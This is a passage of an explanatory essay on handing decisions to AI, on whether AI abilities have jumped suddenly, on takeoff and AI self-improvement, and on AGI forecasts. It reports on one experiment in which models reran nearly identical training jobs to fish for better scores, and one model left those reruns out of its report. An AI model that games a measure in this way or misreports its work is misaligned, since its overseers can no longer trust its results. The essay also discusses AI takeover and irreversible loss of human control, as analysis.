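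That is a good reply to mathematicians who mourn their field, but it is weaker on the question of control. People who know nothing about medicine or law can still vote out the government that regulates doctors and judges. Farrell and Shalizi argue that AGI does not offer a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, people who hand over authority might still face much of the old politics but have less say in it.

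### Irreversibility

Voters can undo most political mistakes at a later election, but they might never be able to undo a handover of decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even a slow loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and a deliberate transfer to a superintelligence would be even harder to reverse. If the superintelligence would return power whenever people asked, they would have delegated authority without giving it up, but if it would not, the outcome would depend entirely on a single judgment, made before the transfer, that it was safe.

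Even a small reduction in the risk of a bad handover can justify waiting. Suppose a good handover would bring benefits for a thousand years and a bad one would be worth nothing. Waiting a year would lose about a thousandth of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if the extra checks lowered the chance of a bad handover by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Nick Bostrom made a far more extreme calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Counting everyone who might ever live, he concluded that lowering the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

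People who are dying now of diseases that AI might cure would weigh this differently, since they could die during a delay. Refusing a handover can also be irreversible. If a rival country builds a superintelligence while others wait, or if people destroy themselves with dangerous weapons, there may be no later chance to reconsider. This is the best reply that supporters of handover have, and Teslo's acquaintance gave it. It shows that handover could be better than extinction, but not that those are the only two choices. In *AI 2040*, governments make waiting possible by acting together.

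Giving AI only partial control, with an end date, would avoid some of the danger. A country might let AI run its power grid for five years, keep people trained to take over, and return control to them for a week each year to make sure that it could. This would be expensive and less efficient, and every country would be tempted to skip the yearly test to keep up with its competitors.

### The consent of later generations

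Even a unanimous vote for handover would bind people who had no part in it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that some debts, such as the cost of a war of independence, benefit posterity, and that laws with an expiry date would make property and government insecure.

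Madison's view that one generation may bind later ones has largely prevailed in practice. Every country binds people not yet born through its borders, debts and constitution. Refusing to hand decisions to AI would bind them too, perhaps to centuries of avoidable illness. But Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, and people have overthrown governments that allowed no amendment. People born after a handover to AI might be unable to amend or overthrow the system they inherit.

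Children who grew up under a competent and kindly AI might accept its rule as readily as people now accept elections. But it would be hard to judge how much their consent meant if the same AI ran their schools and chose their news. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. If people may not do that even to themselves, a generation has a weaker claim to do something similar to its grandchildren.

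So far, nobody has asked people alive today whether they would accept rule by superintelligence. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would get to consent. The employees whom Axios described may understand superintelligence better than almost anyone, but that does not give them the authority to accept its rule for the other eight billion people.

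## Whether AI abilities have risen suddenly

People can give or refuse consent to rule by AI only if they have time to decide. How much time they have depends on how fast AI improves and whether it improves steadily enough for anyone to predict its progress.

Someone who says AI has suddenly become powerful may be describing a capability jump, in which AI does far better on some task than the trend predicted. Or they may have only just noticed how good AI is, or expect a fast takeoff to superintelligence. Any of these can happen without the others.

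A sudden rise in public awareness of AI is easy to mistake for a sudden rise in its abilities. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers had been using the company's GPT-3 models for more than two years, but most people had never tried them. The new model was moderately better and much more convenient to use. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, someone who tries it once every two years will see a 64-fold increase each time, while a researcher who checks every month will see gradual growth.

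### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started the modern dispute about jumps in ability with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used *emergent* to describe abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply from that size. If dangerous abilities arrived in the same way, a company might have no warning before it built a model that had them.

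Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer to an addition problem earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that improves from one correct digit out of four to three still scores zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. By choosing a suitable scoring rule, they also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities abruptly.

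Some jumps remain even with a better scoring method. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem in which a model has to follow a chain of clues. A model with too few layers of computation can't solve it, however its answers are scored. This is a good counterexample to the strongest form of the mirage argument, but the problem is artificial and doesn't show how many useful abilities work this way.

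Schaeffer and colleagues also left open the practical problem of predicting when a model will suddenly become useful. Partial credit is the right measure for a researcher who wants to forecast the next model, but a bank gets no benefit from a sum with three of its four digits correct, and a hacker gets none from breaking three of four defenses. A smoothly rising score helps predict a sudden change in usefulness only if someone knows which score to watch and how high it has to go.

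### How steady progress can look abrupt

Long tasks make the effect much larger. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 0.6% of the time, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.006. At 99% per step it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Number of steps it finishes half the time |
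|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A user would call the first model useless and the last one dependable, although reliability per step rose by less than five percentage points. In the right-hand column, the length of task the model can manage grows tenfold when the error rate falls to a tenth. An error rate that halves at regular intervals is therefore enough to produce exponential growth in task length. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these calculations underestimate their success on long tasks, but learning to fix mistakes would also raise success rates quickly.

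Test scores follow a similar curve even when tasks are short. Researchers often assume that a model's chance of solving a problem is an S-shaped function of the model's skill minus the problem's difficulty. The model succeeds about 5% of the time when its skill is three units below the difficulty, half the time when the two are equal, and about 95% of the time when its skill is three units above. If its skill rose steadily by three units a year, its score would therefore stay near zero for years, rise from 5% to 95% in two years, and then level off.

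AI use can also rise suddenly when the price falls below a threshold. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1,000 to do with AI would cost about $6 two years later. Businesses that had ignored AI might all start using it within a few months, even if the best models had not improved.

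### What the latest measurements show

Identifying a sudden jump in AI ability requires a trend to compare it with. The best-known trend is in what METR calls a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the AI can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

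In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. A few weeks later, it measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood among people who follow the graph as going "from feverish to panicked". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already felt much too low.

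But Opus 4.6 may not have been a jump. The previous leading model, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. On the faster of METR's two trends, that would have risen to about seven and a half hours by the release of Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes that figure. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

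*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newer tests, which include much longer and more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse when success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

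Two reanalyses suggest how reliable the older graph is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So part of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked, and models that kept up the pace beyond half an hour were improving faster than before.

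*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found the clearest change in the pace of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and the best explanation was the arrival in late 2024 of *reasoning models*, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. These brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year on its general index of capabilities since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The measure that showed no acceleration gave models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

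After that break, progress was fast but fairly even for a while. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, and noted that several much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps.

All three measures that sped up deal mostly with programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models on millions of attempts. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that they are weak evidence about ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares a projection based on METR's graph with OpenAI's data on what its own staff get AI to do. The projection gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while OpenAI's central estimate is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since METR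 gives its agents complete instructions and people at work often don't, and some requests at work may be impossible. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard for an employee.

There is fairly good evidence that a limited range of AI abilities jumped once, when reasoning models arrived. Since then, progress has mostly followed a steeper trend than before, but it is much less certain how far that trend extends beyond tasks whose answers a computer can check.

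### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Progress in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 looked far more abrupt than the progress in any of these graphs. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

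On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

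Some trends did point this way. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On the S-shaped curve described above, steady progress could have produced most of that rise. Anyone who extrapolated that progress would have expected AI to run out of test problems around this time.

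But a test whose answers are known cannot measure how far a model is from solving a problem nobody has solved. Time horizons are little help either, because they rate a task by how many hours a skilled person needs to do it. There was no such figure for proving the Riemann hypothesis, since thousands of skilled people had tried and failed. No published trend gave a date for either proof.

The way AI works on such problems helps explain the surprise. OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents could also fail in private, which matters a lot when there are thousands of them. If 5,000 independent attempts each have one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If better models raise the odds of each attempt to one in 1,000, that chance rises to more than 99%, although a single attempt still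 nearly always fails. Real attempts by copies of one model aren't independent, so the true change would be less extreme.

People also supplied part of the approach. Alpöge said he guided Claude until it "far outpaced" him near the end, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents made a smaller advance than it appeared. In November, again with a great deal of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the more difficult case, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

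These results were sudden for mathematics. It is harder to tell whether AI's abilities also jumped, because nobody had been measuring the chance that a large group of agents would solve a famous open problem. The results do show that AI's achievements can be enormously surprising even when its test scores have risen fairly smoothly.

### The argument about takeoff

AI could suddenly get much better at mathematics and still be decades away from superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had the best-known argument about takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008.

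Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one project's AI would start improving itself and leave the rest of the world behind in perhaps weeks or even hours. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same design as a human's and is about a third of the size, yet chimpanzees have far less than a third of human technology. From this he concluded that a modest improvement in design could bring an immense gain in ability, especially once the AI was doing the designing.

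Hanson replied that progress normally comes from many small innovations, which spread because people sell and copy them. No single town outgrew the rest of the world during the industrial revolution, and he argued that no single AI project would either. But Hanson also thought that economic growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and that machines as capable as people might make the economy double every few weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull away from everyone else.

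Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right about what followed. Modern AI learns from data by fairly simple and general methods, as Yudkowsky expected, while Hanson had put more weight on accumulating knowledge piece by piece. But developing it took several rival companies, huge sums of money and much of what people have ever written, and rivals have usually caught up with each new model within months, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

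Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to settle the question in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with about 3% now. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because so many people are trying to build useful AI. Before anyone has a system that can transform the world in a year, someone should have a slightly worse one that is already transforming it over several years.

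That argument assumes that people will use AI if it is useful. So far, AI has proved famous theorems while economic growth has hardly changed, partly because most organizations are slow to adopt AI. AI companies adopt it quickly, so a takeoff could be well under way inside them before it affected economic growth noticeably. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly throughout.

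### A model of AI improving itself

Good's "explosion" of 1959 depended on how hard each further improvement would be to find, which he did not try to estimate. Economists now put that into a single number, *r*. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of the same hardware, and let *R* be all the research anyone has ever put into it. The model assumes

*S* = *R*^*r*

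If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles the software level. To double *S* in general, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But if AI does all the research, it works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that is 0.89, so progress speeds up. At *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. The table assumes, as an illustration, that the first doubling takes three months.

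| *r* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, which people often treat as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. But if *r* is only slightly above 1, ten doublings still take more than a year and a half. The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*, and so does the number of doublings between human level and superintelligence, which nobody knows. *r* would also eventually fall as the best ideas ran out.

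Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 for computer chess, where the records are unusually good, and higher but very uncertain values in some other fields. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a median of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one, with about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years. These estimates come from periods when people did the research and had more computing power every year. If the added computing power caused some of the progress, *r* for research effort alone is lower.

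The most important objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments to run, infinitely fast AI researchers would only double its speed. They might get around this by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how far researchers can replace computing power. In one version of their model, researchers could do so very easily, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter, they hardly could at all. The data are therefore consistent with either a software explosion or a severe bottleneck.

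Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has added evidence for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power to train than outsiders had supposed. This makes rapid progress on existing hardware more plausible. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies find better algorithms by running experiments. Companies may therefore still need enormous data centers to find ways to train models with less computing power.

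### How much of the research AI is doing

The feedback model describes a world where AI does essentially all the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how close companies are to that, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide up computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is steep, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

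METR got a closer look than any other outsider, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the near-doubling of pace that METR found applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

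In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that computing power wasn't the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR also discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

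The best evidence on the other side comes from an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialized AI chips and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, program them, test them and decide when to stop.

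Neither model came close to matching the human method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the testers allowed for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 got no real improvement. When stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its report. Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper did better but still didn't match the human method.

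This is only one research problem, and both models are already out of date. The result is also compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a model can lead a quarter of a company's projects while people choose the projects, check the results and throw out the bad ones, and still fail when it has to do everything alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours of their own, and warns that the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of people's time. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go no more than five times as fast, however good the agents become.

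The evidence therefore supports a real feedback loop, but one that still depends on people. It doesn't yet show whether *r* is above 1. Shorter doubling times would be consistent with a high value, but companies have also hired more researchers and bought far more chips, which could also shorten them. Progress that kept accelerating while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same would be much clearer evidence, but outsiders could see this only if companies published the figures.

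### Why speed matters to institutions

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. METR's long-run trend implies that the length of tasks AI could complete grew about 70-fold over those 40 months. If task length doubled ten times in 19 months, as in the table's third row, all of that growth would fit between two American congressional elections, and voters who disliked it would get their first chance to object at the polls after it was over.

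Sudden jumps in ability cause a different problem from fast progress. Many safety rules, including OpenAI's proposed limits, take effect when a model reaches a measured level. These rules work if developers can see the level approaching, but they work badly if an ability appears between two tests or if people disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

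A slow takeoff would give courts, legislatures and the public several chances to notice and correct mistakes. It would also give people time to get used to each small loss of control, which is how gradual disempowerment works, but they would at least still be able to decide what to do. In a fast takeoff, only safeguards that governments and companies had already set up would help much, and they would have had to agree on them while the danger still looked speculative.

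## Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans

Depending on the forecast, governments have between a few months and most of a century to prepare for AI that surpasses people. In November 2026, one group of forecasters said that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116. Forecasters disagree, but much of the gap exists because they are predicting different events.

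### From Herbert Simon to the researcher surveys

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good's guesses, first 1978 and later the end of the century, were also wrong.

The early record of AI forecasting looks worse than it was because people remember the boldest predictions. Most researchers were more careful. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, most expected machines to take more than twenty years to reach the level of an adult human.

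In modern surveys, respondents give probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 170 people on when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues then ran a series of much larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

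| Survey | Respondents | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Grace and her colleagues had also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions stayed nearly identical.

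The 2023 respondents were also less certain than their median forecast of 2047 suggests. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues report that the respondents as a group gave a 10% chance of machines beating humans at every task by 2027.

### How wording changes the answer

A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too, since jobs consist of tasks. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as evidence that how a question is framed can substantially change the answer.

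Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two. The version about occupations began with questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine. A much smaller change also affected the answers. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave earlier dates than those asked for the chance for a particular year.

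Analysts calculated the 2047 date from researchers' answers, so it could have come out even if no researcher had named that year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each person supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involve judgment.

Even specialists mix up the definitions. The 2026 review attributes to Grace's survey a milestone that comes from Müller and Bostrom, AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier to reach than the one Grace's survey used. Comparing surveys that used the same wording in different years is safer than trusting any one date, and that comparison shows that researchers have come to expect the milestone sooner.

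### An expert panel and a forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers the panel submitted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

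The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would first exist. Assuming this happened before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

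The condition matters because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that it would happen this century. Under that condition, experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and interpolating gives 62.5% by about 2057. Since 80% of 62.5% is 50%, these experts would put the unconditional chance of AGI at 50% by about 2057.

Questions that ask people to predict other people's opinions are also confusing. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on an earlier question of this kind after a critic pointed out an error, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A footnote to the 2026 results adds to the confusion by defining AGI as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

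The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give an earlier date than the panel. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. But both of the February dates were two years later than they had been a year before, and the forecasts predate that autumn's advances in mathematics. Metaculus also uses its own definition of AGI, which has four conditions. One is that the system can assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics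 could delay the date even if AI had overtaken people at every desk job.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of an early date. It is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and US Vice President JD Vance read the story. Many people took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

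The most likely year in a forecast can easily differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the remaining 50% over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median moving from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the AI 2027 scenario, to the end of 2029 by August 2025, and to December 2030 by January 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July he was telling Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI would probably do all AI research by the end of 2028. The milestones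 differ, so these dates do not form a single series, but the changes of direction are clear.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, the group's forecasts changed far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

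Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the forecast from even the most aggressive version of their own model was a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The group then made simple extrapolations of recent trends, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also used their older model, which simulates many possible futures, keeping only those in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of the simulated futures.

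Most of these methods rely on information from Anthropic or on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores rose at 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

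How far a surprising measurement should change a forecast depends partly on how often such measurements are wrong. Suppose a speedup this large had a 4% chance of being real, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After the report, the chance that it was real would be 25%. If METR would report a speedup that was not real only 2% of the time, the chance would be about 63%. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for readers to tell which case is closer to the truth. The group has other evidence for its view, but it changed its forecast a lot because of one report.

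Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting team that watches for global catastrophes, also changed its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. According to Sentinel's blog, its forecasters' individual medians that spring had been 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, a twenty-year spread that the single team date does not show. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

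Forecasters tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* compares the dates that a group of well-known forecasters have published for AGI. During 2025 only one of them moved his date earlier, but between January and April 2026 everyone who changed a date moved it earlier. This could be a sensible response to the same news, but it means ten forecasters who agree may provide little more evidence than two or three.

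### Why the dates are decades apart

| Who | What has to happen | When they answered | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI alone is worth more to a company than the world's best human AI researchers | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The same |
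| Metaculus users | A system meets four tests, one of them robotic | February 2026 | Median 2033 | None |
| Superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | April to May 2026 | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | April to May 2026 | Median 2050 | The same |
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | Median 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
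| AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | Median 2116 | The same |

Replacing AI researchers means automating one occupation, in companies that adopt new models immediately and can check much of the work by computer. The panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate, such as psychotherapist or diplomat, could delay it for years. It also has to be on sale at a reasonable price, whereas a company could keep a superhuman AI researcher to itself. Someone who thought progress would be slow outside AI companies could therefore expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and the panel's AGI in the 2040s without contradiction.

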